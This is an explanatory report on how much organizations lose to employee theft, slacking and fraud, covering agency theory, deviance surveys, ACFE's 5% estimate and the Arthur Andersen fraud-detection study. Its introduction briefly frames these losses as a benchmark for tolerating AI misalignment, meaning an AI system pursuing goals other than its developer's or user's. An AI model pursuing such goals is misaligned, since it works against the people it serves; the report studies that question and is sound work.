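# How much organizations lose to self-interested employees, and whether that loss is a fair benchmark for AI misalignment

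## What counts as a loss from employees' self-interest?

Organizations pay people to act on their behalf, but those people also have their own interests. Some employees steal or pad their expenses, and many more put somewhat less time and care into the job than they are paid for. Economists, criminologists and organizational psychologists have tried to measure what this costs, but their methods differ so much that they often measure different things.

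The figures also matter for the newer question of AI misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of something other than what its developer or user intends. If firms prosper with imperfectly loyal staff, they may be able to tolerate some misalignment too. Using human employees to judge how much requires knowing how large the losses from their self-interest are and what the estimates count.

### Agency cost

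Economists treat losses from employees' self-interest as a problem between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines their relationship as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. If both parties look after their own interests, the agent will not always decide as the principal wants, and the principal cannot prevent this without cost.

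An imaginary wholesaler of bathroom fittings has revenue of $5 million a year. The owner once did everything herself, but she now employs 20 people, who work a total of 40,000 paid hours a year and cost her $1 million. Her firm has all three parts of Jensen and Meckling's agency cost.

She spends $15,000 a year on monitoring, made up of stock counts, invoice checks and running a bonus scheme. The bonus scheme counts as monitoring because Jensen and Meckling use the word to cover budget limits, operating rules and pay policies as well as watching people.

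Bonding is what the agent spends, or gives up, to guarantee good conduct. To get authority over discounts, her sales manager took out a bond that compensates her if he cheats, and he agreed to seek her signature on any discount above 10%. The premium and the good orders lost while he waits for her signature total $5,000.

The rest is the residual loss. Two sales representatives each spend 400 working hours a year on a side business, which costs her $40,000 at $50 an hour. A driver takes home fittings worth $19,000. Twelve other employees each stretch a break by a quarter of an hour about 15 times a year, which adds up to 45 hours, or roughly $1,000. The residual loss is therefore $60,000, and the total agency cost is $80,000.

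Residual loss covers more than misconduct. Jensen and Meckling measure it against the decisions that would have served the principal best, so it also includes the loss when a buyer breaks no rule but stays with an expensive supplier because switching would be tedious. Misconduct surveys and stock counts miss this kind of loss. Figures for theft or absence also leave out the costs of monitoring and bonding. For example, a firm can report very little theft because it spends a lot on guards.

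Jensen and Meckling developed their theory only for owners and top managers. They said that agency costs arise at every level of an organization, but are harder to analyze at lower levels because the contracts there are more varied and less explicit. They also warned that a positive agency cost doesn't prove waste, just as the price of iron ore doesn't prove that the world is inefficient.

### Kinds of misbehavior

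Psychologists start from the acts, which they usually call counterproductive work behavior. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Gruys and Sackett, 2003) examined how eleven categories of this behavior relate to one another in a sample of 343 university alumni. The categories include theft, misuse of information, poor attendance, unsafe behavior and drug use. The paper's definition, which the reference entry *Personality and Counterproductive Work Behavior* repeats, covers any intentional behavior by a member that the organization views as "contrary to its legitimate interests".

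Other researchers used fewer categories. Robinson and Bennett (1995), in *A Typology of Deviant Workplace Behaviors*, classified acts by how serious they were and by whether they harmed people or the organization. This gave four types: production deviance (such as working slowly), property deviance, political deviance (such as gossip or favoritism) and personal aggression. Spector and colleagues (2006), in *The Dimensionality of Counterproductivity*, used five: abuse of others, production deviance, sabotage, theft and withdrawal, which covers lateness and absence. They kept these separate because a single score might hide what drives each one.

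These schemes help explain behavior, but estimating its cost requires sorting it by what the employer loses. Each kind of loss has its own natural unit.

| What the employer loses | Typical acts | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Money | False invoices, padded expenses, kickbacks | Dollars, or share of revenue |
| Goods | Taking stock or equipment | Share of sales |
| Time | Absence, late arrival, long breaks, private internet use | Share of paid hours or days |
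| Effort | Slow or careless work while present | Output per hour |
| Data | Copying customer lists, selling records | Cost per incident |

Lost time and lost effort are easy to confuse. Employers can measure absence by counting who is at work, but they can infer slack effort only from output, which also depends on tools, customers and luck.

Acts in any of the five rows can differ in intent. Vardi and Wiener (1996), in *Misbehavior in Organizations*, distinguish misbehavior intended to benefit the employee, to benefit the organization, or to do damage. The wholesaler's driver belongs to the first group. A salesman who lies about the lead content of a tap to win the firm an order belongs to the second, and a storeman who smashes a pallet of basins after a quarrel belongs to the third. Vardi and Wiener attribute the second kind mostly to strong loyalty, so a more loyal workforce would not necessarily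 commit less of it. Vadera and Pratt (2013), in *Love, Hate, Ambivalence, or Indifference?*, divide workplace crimes in nearly the same way, into pro-organizational, anti-organizational and nonaligned.

Fraud investigators use a narrower term, occupational fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), defines it as using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets. Its three branches are misappropriation of assets, corruption and financial statement fraud. The smashed pallet falls outside this definition, and so does loafing, unless one stretches "resources" to include paid time.

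Plenty of costly behavior has nothing to do with self-interest. A packer who ships the wrong tap by mistake costs the firm money, but she wasn't seeking anything for herself. A storeman at home with influenza is not shirking. Neither is a counter assistant who reads her phone when the shop is empty, since the owner pays her to be available and she is.

Protest is harder to classify. If the drivers slow down because the owner has withheld their overtime pay, they do so on purpose and it costs her money. Whether the slowdown is counterproductive depends on what counts as "legitimate", and the standard definition leaves that judgment to the organization, which is a party to the dispute. O'Boyle and colleagues note that some researchers study revenge and retribution as a separate subset. That separation seems right here, because a loss that the employer provoked is weak evidence of how selfish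 employees are.

These cases are hard to separate in the data. A visitor who finds an employee absent may not know whether they are ill or skipping work, and missing stock can result from staff theft, shoplifting or a miscount. Mistakes can also reflect self-interest, because people who care little about a job make more of them. An estimate will overstate self-interest if it counts every absence as skipping work, and understate it if it accepts every sick note.

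### From acts to percentages

Suppose all the wholesaler's employees answered an anonymous questionnaire truthfully. Fifteen of the 20 would admit to breaking a rule in the past year: the two representatives, the driver and the twelve who stretch their breaks. That 75% is a prevalence, the share of people who did something at least once in a stated period. It doesn't measure how often they did it or how much it cost. The representatives and the driver account for $59,000 of the $60,000 loss. Replacing those three with honest employees would cut the loss by about 98% but lower the prevalence only to 60%.

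In real surveys, too, many workers misbehave, but mostly in minor ways. *Theft, daydreaming and everything in between* (HR Law Canada, 2025) describes a sample of workers of whom only 27% were "minimal deviants", people who avoid most misbehavior. The researchers add that even that share may be too high, since respondents like to look good. But the frequent acts were daydreaming, extra breaks and snarky remarks, and theft was rare. It would be accurate to report that about three-quarters of these workers misbehave, but that figure is almost no help in estimating how much money their employers lose.

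Some scales also ask about frequency. The Workplace Deviance Scale, as the Quality Improvement Center for Workforce Development describes it, asks people how often in the past year they did each of 19 things. Twelve concern the organization, such as taking property without permission or deliberately working slowly, and seven concern other people, such as acting rudely, so someone can raise their total score through rudeness alone. To estimate a loss from these answers, a researcher has to multiply the number of people by how often each of them acts and by the cost of each act, which the scale doesn't measure.

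Records of detected cases also leave out losses that nobody found. If the owner catches the driver with $3,000 worth of taps in his van and dismisses him, her records will show one fraud and a $3,000 loss, although the true residual loss is $60,000. They misrepresent the typical offense too, because employers rarely investigate minor ones such as long coffee breaks. ACFE concedes that the true extent of fraud may never be fully measurable, because fraud depends on concealment.

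The loss rate also depends on the base, the total the loss is divided by. The single loss from the two representatives' side business gives three loss rates, depending on which base is used.

| Base | Firm's yearly total | Loss | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5 million | $40,000 | 0.8% |
| Paid hours | 40,000 | 800 hours | 2% |
| Payroll | $1 million | $40,000 | 4% |

The rate on payroll is twice the rate on hours because the representatives earn $50 an hour and the average employee costs $25. The rate on revenue is lower because payroll is only a fifth of revenue at this firm, which passes much of its customers' money on to the manufacturers. Multiplying 4% of payroll by that fifth gives 0.8% of revenue. At a consultancy with equally honest staff that spends 60% of its revenue on wages, the same 4% of payroll would be 2.4% of revenue.

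All three rates also depend on the assumption that a lost hour is worth the pay for it. The owner has lost $100,000 if the representatives would have used those 800 hours to bring in orders with a gross profit of $100,000, but almost nothing if they had no one left to sell to.

Published figures sometimes apply a percentage of one total to a different total without much notice. ACFE reports that fraud examiners estimate organizations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year, then applies that percentage to gross world product, about $111 trillion in 2024, to get more than $5.5 trillion. But when a manufacturer sells a tap to a wholesaler who sells it to a plumber, total revenue counts the tap twice, while world product counts only the value each seller adds. A theft rate on sales and an idleness rate on hours also have different bases, so both have to be converted to dollars before they can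 be added.

### Ways of measuring

Researchers and trade bodies rely on six main methods:

- Expert estimates come from asking people who know the field, such as fraud examiners, what share they think organizations lose.
- Case files record what investigators found in incidents that had already come to light; ACFE's 2026 study draws on 2,402 of them.
- Self-reports ask employees, often anonymously, what they have done, and so reach acts that no one else saw, provided that people are candid.
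- Audits compare records with things, for example the stock in the books with the stock on the shelves.
- Unannounced visits send someone to a workplace without warning to count who is there.
- Natural experiments use an outside event that changes some people's incentives or supervision and leaves other people's alone, and compare how the two groups behave.

These methods would give very different sums for the wholesaler. The case file would show $3,000. A stock audit would show the driver's $19,000, plus or minus any miscounts, but none of the loss from the sales representatives. The questionnaire would yield 15 admissions but no dollar amounts. A visitor might notice that the representatives are out, but their job requires that, so their absence wouldn't reveal a loss.

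Residual loss, as Jensen and Meckling defined it, can only be measured by comparison with an agent who has no conflicting interest, so none of this measures it. Some economists use a manager who owns the firm as a stand-in for such an agent. In *Agency Costs and Ownership Structure*, Ang, Cole and Lin (2000) compared 1,708 small American corporations, treating those whose manager was the sole shareholder as a baseline with zero agency cost. Agency costs were higher where an outsider ran the firm, and they fell as the manager's ownership share rose. But firms with and without outside managers also differ in many other ways, which a comparison across firms cannot fully account for.

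In *Agency Costs in Small Firms* (2021), Bianchi and Luomaranta used Finnish records from 2006 to 2014, covering around 110,000 companies, most of them tiny. They followed the same chief executive in the same firm through years with and without majority ownership. Value added per worker was 1.9% higher in the years of majority ownership. An executive might buy shares because he expects a good year, so they also looked at changes of chief executive that followed outside shocks. The shock least likely to be related to the business was the illness of a spouse who did not work at the firm, which could push a chief executive to step down. The estimated gain using such shocks was about 2.8%. Chief executives who held a majority also took fewer days off and held fewer posts at other companies, which suggests that part of the gain came from effort.

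That figure is probably as close as anyone has come to observing an agency cost directly in ordinary small firms, but it covers only part of the loss. It compares majority owners with other chief executives, many of whom may hold some shares, so it does not show the full difference that perfect loyalty would make. The pattern did not hold in listed companies, where more ownership by the chief executive went with lower productivity overall. The estimate also covers only the chief executive of each firm, and drivers, storemen and sales representatives have the same reasons to slack or steal under an owner-manager as under anyone else.

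## How many ordinary employees break the rules?

Most of what researchers know about misconduct by sales clerks, nurses and factory workers comes from asking them, so it depends on whether they reply and tell the truth.

### What employees admit

*Theft by Employees in Work Organizations* (1983) is an unusually detailed study by the sociologists John Clark and Richard Hollinger for the National Institute of Justice, a research branch of the US Justice Department. They mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of employees at every level of 47 organizations in and around Minneapolis, Cleveland and Dallas: 16 department-store chains, 21 hospitals and 10 electronics manufacturers. The 9,175 people who replied said how often in the past year they had done each act on a list at their current workplace.

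| Act in the past year | Retail | Hospitals | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a long lunch or break without approval | 56% | 57% | 72% |
| Came in late or left early | 32% | 29% | 44% |
| Used sick leave when not sick | 17% | 33% | 38% |
| Did slow or sloppy work | 16% | 11% | 13% |
| Took merchandise, hospital supplies or raw materials | 7% | 27% | 14% |
| Got paid for more hours than they worked | 6% | 6% | 9% |
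| Claimed back more expenses than they had spent | 2% | 1% | 8% |

Fewer respondents generally admitted to the more serious acts. Across the three industries, about 70% admitted to at least one offense involving time, effort, or drink and drugs at work, and about a third admitted to at least one of the listed thefts. Industries with more of the first kind of offense didn't always have more theft. Electronics workers, for example, were the most likely to stretch their breaks but the least likely to take property.

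That third also includes employees whose offenses were very mild. In the shops, 29% had misused the staff discount, while only about 3% had taken or "borrowed" cash. A clerk who buys her cousin a coat at the staff price counts the same as one who steals all the cash in the till. Hospital staff most often took linen, gowns and bandages, although 8% had taken or used medication meant for patients.

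Some retailers had four times as much employee theft as other retailers, and some hospitals had twice as much as other hospitals, so an average across all firms is a poor guide to any one of them. The surrounding city seemed to matter much less than the employer. Dallas–Fort Worth had nearly twice as many reported larcenies per person as Cleveland, but Clark and Hollinger found no significant difference in employee theft between them.

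Much of the later research doesn't produce percentages like these because it uses the Workplace Deviance Scale, which Bennett and Robinson (2000) built in *Development of a measure of workplace deviance* to compare people with one another. Stewart (2015), in *QUIZ Are you a work deviant?*, a newspaper quiz based on their results, describes the underlying study as an anonymous survey of 1,000 workers in Toledo, Ohio. The items about harming the organization had an internal reliability of 0.81, and those about harming other people had 0.78, so people who admit to one item on a list tend to admit to the others.

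*Exploring new technology based employee deviant work behaviors* lists seven possible answers for each item: 1 is never, 2 is once a year, 3 is twice a year, 4 is several times a year, 5 is monthly, 6 is weekly and 7 is daily. Adding up these numbers ranks people reasonably well but doesn't measure how much they misbehave. Someone who does each of two behaviors twice a year scores 3 + 3 = 6, while someone who does one daily and never does the other scores 7 + 1 = 8. The first person misbehaves four times a year and the second more than 200 times, but their scores differ by only two points.

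More recent surveys show a similar pattern, in which misusing work time is common and stealing money is rare. *The State of Workplace Theft in 2025* (Brooks, 2025) reports on a survey of 1,000 workers by the business advice site Business.com. In that survey, 54% admitted doing personal tasks on the clock, fewer than 1% admitted stealing money, and a third admitted to nothing on the list. The survey deserves less weight than the academic ones because the site is a commercial publisher and its headline, that two out of three workers steal "time, supplies, and more", puts naps in the same category as embezzlement. In the sample that HR Law Canada described, just 4% of workers engaged in every kind of misbehavior on the researchers' list.

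### Whether the answers are true

People who steal may be less willing to return a questionnaire about stealing, and only 54% of the employees in Clark and Hollinger's sample replied. Many of the rest had already left their jobs, and after allowing for this, the researchers put the response rate among current staff at up to 65–70%. If two-thirds of staff reply and a third of those admit theft, the true share could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the others had stolen, to 56%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure could still be well above or below a third.

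Those who do reply may understate what they did, either out of caution or because they don't consider it theft. Clark and Hollinger cite a 1974 survey by Tatham of 100 retail employees, in which 49 admitted taking things from the company and 41 of them said they felt no guilt. Typical explanations were that everyone does it and that the items weren't worth much. Asking about a specific act, such as taking bandages home, should therefore get more accurate answers than asking about "stealing".

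Many job applicants admit to past theft, even though they have an obvious reason to deny it. *Thievery inside*, an article on employee theft, reports that 12% of applicants in one set of tests said they had stolen from a previous employer, and that 21 years later 32% of more than 100,000 applicants said so. These admissions alone don't show whether theft became more common or people became more willing to talk about it.

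Researchers have tried to get around the problem with the randomized-response method, in which each person privately flips a coin. Anyone who gets heads must say "yes", and anyone who gets tails answers honestly whether they stole from their employer in the past year. A "yes" doesn't reveal that someone stole, because they may have flipped heads.

Suppose 1,000 employees do this and 700 say yes. About 500 of them got heads and had to. The other 200 must come from the 500 or so who got tails, so the share who stole is

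(0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 40%.

This protection makes the estimate less precise, because half of the answers contain no information about theft and the coin adds noise. In this example, the researcher needs about three and a half times as many people to match the precision of honest answers to a direct question. The method also works only if people follow the instructions. Some honest employees will hate saying "yes" to a question about theft, even when they get heads. If a tenth of those who get heads say "no" instead, the share of yes answers falls from 70% to 65%, and the estimate drops from 40% to 30%.

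Testing such a method properly requires people whose conduct the researchers already know. Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning*, interviewed people whom the authorities had already identified as committing social security fraud. The interviewers didn't know about the fraud, and the respondents didn't know that the researchers knew. Every denial was therefore false, so the researchers could compare how often people answered truthfully under each method.

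Another method, the unmatched-count technique, lets people report stealing without answering yes to a question about it. The researcher randomly divides people into two groups and gives the first a list of, say, five harmless statements. The second group gets the same five plus one about stealing from an employer. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of the second group have stolen, but nobody can tell which ones.

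Wimbush and Dalton (1997), in *Base Rate for Employee Theft*, used both techniques on employees with access to cash, supplies, merchandise or goods that are easy to turn into cash. Both methods put the theft rate above 50%, depending on how much someone has to take before the theft counts as nontrivial. The agreement is reassuring because the methods can go wrong in different ways, since one requires people to follow the result of a coin flip and the other only requires them to count.

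Some of the gap between Wimbush and Dalton's figure and Clark and Hollinger's one-third is probably due to people hiding what they've done when someone asks them directly. But opportunity also matters a great deal, and Wimbush and Dalton chose people with something to steal, while Clark and Hollinger sampled staff of all kinds. The Saturday Evening Post's *Hard Truths* describes how employers in the 1930s and 1940s hired Leonarde Keeler, a pioneer of the polygraph, to test their staff. At a summer resort in Michigan, he found irregularities among eleven of the twelve bartenders, who confessed to pocketing money. Those bartenders handled a lot of loose cash, so we can infer little from them about accountants or gardeners.

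Employers' records give a much lower figure than either survey. A 1990 report on honesty tests by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, reviewed studies in which employers had caught 2% to 10% of their hires stealing. These figures leave out theft that nobody found or investigated.

### The claim that 75% of employees steal

Advice to employers often includes a higher figure than any of these. EMC Insurance's *Tips for preventing employee theft and dishonesty* attributes to the US Chamber of Commerce an estimate that 75% of employees steal at least once and that half of those steal repeatedly. The Saturday Evening Post also attributes the 75% figure to the Chamber, but reports that "most" of those employees, rather than half, steal repeatedly. Neither passage describes a survey sample or defines stealing.

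A report on workplace dishonesty from the ASIS International Foundation, a research body for the security profession, says that as many as 75% of employees have "stolen or otherwise harmed" their employer. Its sources include Hollinger and Clark's 1983 work, but their survey found theft by about a third of employees. Roughly 70%, much closer to the report's figure, admitted to long breaks, false sick days and the like. The words "or otherwise harmed" may make the report's claim defensible, but people can easily drop them when repeating it.

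The claim that three-quarters of employees steal is older than the survey that writers now cite for it. *A Matter of Honesty* (1984), an article in Ensign, a magazine of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, quotes a claim that "76 percent of all employees steal from the companies they work for" and attributes it to the January 29, 1976 issue of the Deseret News, a Utah newspaper. Clark and Hollinger didn't begin collecting data until 1978. None of these references leads to a survey in which three-quarters of employees admitted theft.

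Another figure that seems to support it is flawed because it combines people who had stolen with people who would only consider it. *Battling workplace theft* (Jacoby, 1999) reported on a survey by Michael G. Kessler & Associates, a forensic accounting firm, in which 79% of workers said they had stolen from their employers or would consider it. In a later Kessler survey, which Hollinger discussed in a 2014 column, 35% admitted having ever stolen goods or services. This is close to the result Hollinger and Clark had published three decades earlier, although theirs covered a single year and the Kessler figure covers a whole working life.

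The 75% claim could still be true if theft is defined loosely. If anyone who has ever taken a pen home from work counts as a thief, the real share may well be higher. But that share would be very little help in estimating what employers lose.

### What common misbehavior costs

When most people break a rule, an employer can't solve the problem by hiring better people. Between 30% and 60% of people failed the honesty tests that the Office of Technology Assessment examined. In the studies that followed people into their jobs, employers never detected any theft by 73% to 97% of those who had failed. Some of them may have stolen undetected, but an employer who relied on the tests would have to turn away a large share of applicants, many of them probably honest.

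A high prevalence of rule-breaking doesn't imply a large loss. Clark and Hollinger's frequencies give a rough estimate of the time lost to long breaks. If "almost daily" means 200 times a year, "about once a week" means 50, "4 to 12 times" means 8 and "1 to 3 times" means 2, the average retail employee took about 22 long breaks a year and the average electronics employee about 50. If each break ran over by 15 minutes, the yearly loss per employee was 5.5 hours in retail and 12.5 in electronics, or about 0.3% and 0.6% of a 2,000-hour working year. If each ran over by an hour, which seems unlikely, the losses would be 1.1% and 2.5%.

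Retail employers may have lost about a third of one percent of paid time to long breaks, even though 56% of their staff took them. The share of staff who took long breaks is also a poor measure of the difference between the two industries. It was less than a third higher in electronics than in retail, but the number of long breaks was more than twice as high.

For theft, by contrast, prevalence can understate the loss. On the same assumptions, the average retail employee took merchandise a little less than once a year. If the typical item was worth $20, the loss was about $17 per employee. If one employee in a thousand also embezzled $50,000, that would add $50 per employee, about three times the cost of the pilfered merchandise, but it would raise the share of employees who steal by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

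## Do organizations really lose five percent of revenue to fraud?

A single embezzler can cost an employer more than years of pilfering by everyone else, so surveys of ordinary employees miss much of the money. The best-known estimate of fraud losses comes instead from people who investigate fraud. According to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), organizations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year. At that rate, the wholesaler of bathroom fittings would lose $250,000 annually. She would probably notice a loss that large, since it equals a quarter of her payroll, or $12,500 for each of her 20 employees.

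### Where the 5% comes from

The figure comes from the opinions of ACFE's members. For its *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), ACFE asked them for their best estimate, based on experience, of the percentage of revenue the typical organization loses to fraud in a given year. The median answer was 5%. The 2026 edition gives the same figure.

ACFE also collects real fraud cases in the same survey, but it doesn't calculate the 5% from them. For the 2026 edition, it asked certified fraud examiners to describe the largest case of occupational fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, which together involved losses of more than $3.4 billion.

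Nobody could calculate a loss rate from these cases. Each examiner described only one case, although 29% of them had investigated more than 20 in the past two years, and organizations where nobody found any fraud don't appear at all. When executives falsify the accounts, ACFE also counts the amount of the misstatement as a loss, so a company that invents $1 million of sales adds $1 million to the total even if it lost no cash.

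The estimate has been 5% since 2010, down from 6% in 2004 (Journal of Accountancy, *Fraud*) and 7% in the 2008 edition (Claims Journal, *Occupational Fraud Costing U.S. Organizations 7% of Revenues, Examiners Report*). Claims Journal (2012) reports the first of the world totals below.

| Edition | Median estimate | Economy covered | Projected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 6% | United States | $660 billion |
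| 2008 | 7% | United States | $994 billion |
| 2012 | 5% | World | More than $3.5 trillion |
| 2016 | 5% | World | Up to $3.7 trillion |
| 2026 | 5% | World | More than $5.5 trillion |

The estimate fell from 7% to 5% in the 2010 edition, which was also the first to include cases from outside the United States. A different group of people was answering, so the drop doesn't show that fraud became less common. The steady 5% since then doesn't show that fraud has stayed the same, either. People tend to guess round numbers, and the median stays at 5% as long as fewer than half of them guess lower and fewer than half guess higher. The projected loss has risen since 2012 only because the world economy has grown.

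It is also unclear whose fraud the 5% covers. Claims Journal described the 2008 figure as fraud by "accountants, managers and other employees". But the Journal of Accountancy's *Biennial report details fraud's impact worldwide* (2014) reports that ACFE asked about "all types of fraud" for the 2014 edition. That would include fraud by customers who pay with stolen cards and by suppliers who bill for goods they never sent.

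In calculating the $5.5 trillion, ACFE also applied a share of revenue to value added, which makes the total too low if the 5% is right. If the wholesaler pays suppliers $3.5 million of her $5 million revenue, her firm adds $1.5 million of value. Five percent of her revenue is $250,000, but ACFE's method would put her loss at 5% of the value added, or $75,000.

Another flaw inflates the total. ACFE asks about the typical organization, but large organizations account for much of the world's revenue and may lose a smaller share of it. If nine firms with revenue of $1 million each lose 5%, and a tenth with revenue of $91 million loses 1%, the typical firm loses 5% but the ten together lose only about 1.4% of their combined revenue.

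In its 2016 report, ACFE conceded that the estimate rests "solely on the opinions of our survey participants" rather than data about actual losses. It argued that nobody can collect data on frauds that remain hidden, and that thousands of examiners with tens of thousands of years of combined experience probably understand the harm as well as anyone.

That experience is a good reason to trust examiners on how people commit fraud, but a weaker reason to trust them on how much fraud there is. Organizations call in examiners when something looks wrong, so examiners see a lot of fraud and fewer of the firms where nothing happened. They also rarely find out about the frauds they missed. And they have a commercial interest in a high figure, since ACFE suggests using the 2026 report to sell fraud prevention to managers and clients.

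### What companies know they have lost

Another ACFE survey, from March 2025, asked for actual losses as well as opinions. *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies* (ACFE and Anti-Fraud Collaboration, 2025) put 29 questions to ACFE members and to members of accounting, auditing and directors' associations. Of the 1,049 responses, 396 were usable. Employees and board members reported their company's revenue and its known losses from all fraud, whether by insiders or outsiders. The median known loss was 1.07% of revenue in 2023 and 1.06% in 2024.

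All the respondents also estimated what a typical US public company loses, including fraud that nobody detects. Their median answer was 2.5%, half of ACFE's worldwide figure, perhaps because public companies have better controls than other organizations. But the answers also varied with the respondent's job. Board and audit committee members said 2%, employees said 3%, and outsiders such as consultants, external auditors and regulators said 4%.

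Everyone was answering the same question about the same companies, so at least some of that difference must come from the respondents' roles. Consultants often arrive after something has gone wrong, while directors mostly hear what managers choose to tell them. It's hard to say which group's answers are more accurate.

ACFE and the Anti-Fraud Collaboration argue that known losses understate the total, because some frauds stay hidden and companies can't always work out the full cost of the rest. About half of internal frauds go undetected for more than a year, so some that were under way in 2023 and 2024 would not yet have been in the figures.

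This makes known loss a lower bound for any one company that has counted correctly, but it doesn't make 1.07% a lower bound for US public companies in general, because the respondents weren't a random sample. People at companies with serious fraud problems have more reason to fill in a fraud survey, and 60% of the employees who responded were fraud examiners or internal auditors. Companies with little fraud and no one assigned to look for it are probably underrepresented.

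The figure seems high. A company with revenue of $1 billion would know of $10.7 million in fraud every year, or about a hundred cases of the median size in ACFE's 2026 files. Outsiders probably account for much of it. Respondents rated how likely six kinds of fraud were. The three most likely were all external (cyberfraud, payment fraud by customers, and fraud by vendors and sellers), and the three least likely were all internal (embezzlement and other theft of assets, bribery and corruption, and false financial statements). The ratings don't measure how much money is lost to each kind, and a rare fraud can be very expensive, but they make it hard to attribute the whole 1% to employees.

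### Checking payments at random

An organization can also measure fraud without waiting to catch anyone, by drawing a random sample of payments and investigating each of them.

Suppose a housing agency pays out $100 million a year, and investigators check a random sample of payments worth $1 million. They find that $18,000 went to tenants who had lied about their income, $10,000 went out because clerks had misread a form, and $2,000 went to a tenant an official had invented. The losses are 3% of the sample, which suggests the agency loses about $3 million a year, but fraud by insiders is only 0.2% of the payments sampled.

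*Measuring the cost of fraud* (Button, Gee and Brooks, 2012) analyzed 132 of these exercises from nine countries. By *The Financial Cost of Fraud 2017*, a report by the accounting firm Crowe and the University of Portsmouth, the collection had grown to 558 exercises covering £13.27 trillion of spending. Each exercise had to use a statistically valid sample, check each item in it for evidence of fraud or error, and have outside validation. Losses ranged from 0.02% to 27.15% of expenditure and averaged 5.85%.

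In 2016 ACFE cited an earlier edition's average of 5.6% as support for its own 5%. This is weak support, because the two figures measure different things. Crowe's figure is a share of expenditure rather than revenue, and it combines fraud with honest error because some of the exercises didn't separate them. *Measuring the cost of fraud* also acknowledges that most of the data come from large public-sector organizations. Much of the spending is on areas such as social security, healthcare and tax credits, where the person cheating is often a claimant or a supplier rather than an employee.

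Crowe rejects the kind of evidence ACFE uses. It excludes opinion surveys because the answers tend to vary with how serious people think the problem is at the time. It also excludes totals of detected fraud because a rise could mean either more fraud or better detection.

Crowe's average rose from 4.57% in 1997–2007 to 6.54% in 2014–2016, and ICAEW's *Reactive firms are victim to rocketing cost of financial fraud* (2021) gives a later average of 8.58%, while ACFE's estimate stayed at 5% for most of this period. Either fraud was rising and the examiners' median did not reflect it, or Crowe's average rose for some other reason.

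Part of the rise may come from changes in what people measured. There were 25 exercises in 1997–2001 and 268 in 2012–2016, so the later average includes many kinds of spending that nobody had examined before. Where organizations measured the same spending repeatedly, the losses usually fell. In the 2012 paper, the average rate was 5.40% at the first measurement and 4.61% at the last.

Random checks are probably the best method available for a public benefits program, but applying the results elsewhere causes problems. FM magazine's *Fraud costs UK companies an estimated £103 billion per year* (2015) reports that researchers applied the 5.6% rate to the 1,709 companies on the London Stock Exchange. A rate that comes mostly from public bodies is weak evidence of what an oil company or a supermarket loses, and even weaker evidence of what its own staff take. Crowe, which sells loss measurement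 to clients, also applied its 5.85% rate to world GDP and got $4.39 trillion.

### What Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

Checking payments is unlikely to uncover fraud by the executives who prepare the accounts. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of an auditor to estimate how much of this kind of fraud goes undetected.

In 2001 Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including the energy company Enron. The Enron scandal that autumn led to Andersen's collapse, and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to look hard for problems, since they might be blamed for any they missed. Journalists and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, also had good reason to look hard at these companies. Fraud was therefore more likely to be discovered at Andersen's former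 clients than at other companies.

To turn this into an estimate, Dyck and colleagues assume that Andersen's clients had been committing fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. The share of fraud that people detect in normal times is then

share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught.

Other companies were presumably just as dishonest as Andersen's former clients. So if 6% of the former clients are caught committing fraud and only 2% of other companies are, the detection rate at the other companies is 2/6, or one-third.

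The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. Using four definitions of misconduct, they counted cases that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

| Type of misconduct | Cases | Share detected in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 21 | 29% |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
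| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the US securities regulator | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate of the detection rate is 33%. It pools the restatements with the frauds that auditors exposed, because a new auditor is most likely to find these. The 95% confidence interval is 24% to 45%, which implies that total fraud is 2.2 to 4.1 times the detected amount. In an average year from 1998 to early 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came out. Dividing that by the detection rate suggests that about 10% were committing securities fraud, whether or not it came out.

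Dyck and colleagues call this a lower bound, because new auditors and journalists surely missed some frauds at Andersen's former clients too. But the estimate of hidden fraud would be too high if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies to begin with, or if suspicion led to lawsuits against innocent companies.

The researchers compared misconduct at Andersen's clients and other companies in 1998–2000, using eight measures. After allowing for differences such as size and industry, they found no significant excess at Andersen's clients on any of them. They repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded and the ratio should have returned to about 1. It was 0.98 for enforcement releases and 1.12 for restatements, which is reassuring. It was 0.63 for lawsuits, but with only 53 cases, that could be chance or a real difference between the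 two groups.

The estimate for frauds that auditors exposed is also fragile, rising from 29% to 59% if communication and transport companies are left out. Leaving them out barely changes the estimate for restatements. A 2014 draft by the same researchers concluded that only a quarter of frauds come to light and that one in seven large companies was committing fraud. "About a third" is a reasonable but imprecise summary of the evidence.

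All of this is alleged fraud against investors, not theft from the employer. The companies settled out of court, so no one proved that they intended to deceive. In one case, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not disclosing that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's, a scheme that brought money into the company.

Dyck and colleagues also estimate that corporate fraud costs shareholders 1.6% of the value of their shares each year, or $830 billion in 2021. They rely on earlier research for the loss from each fraud, which is 25% of the company's value if the fraud comes out and about 11% if it stays hidden. Weighted by the detection rate, the average loss is about 16%. With 10% of companies committing fraud, that averages to 1.6% across all companies.

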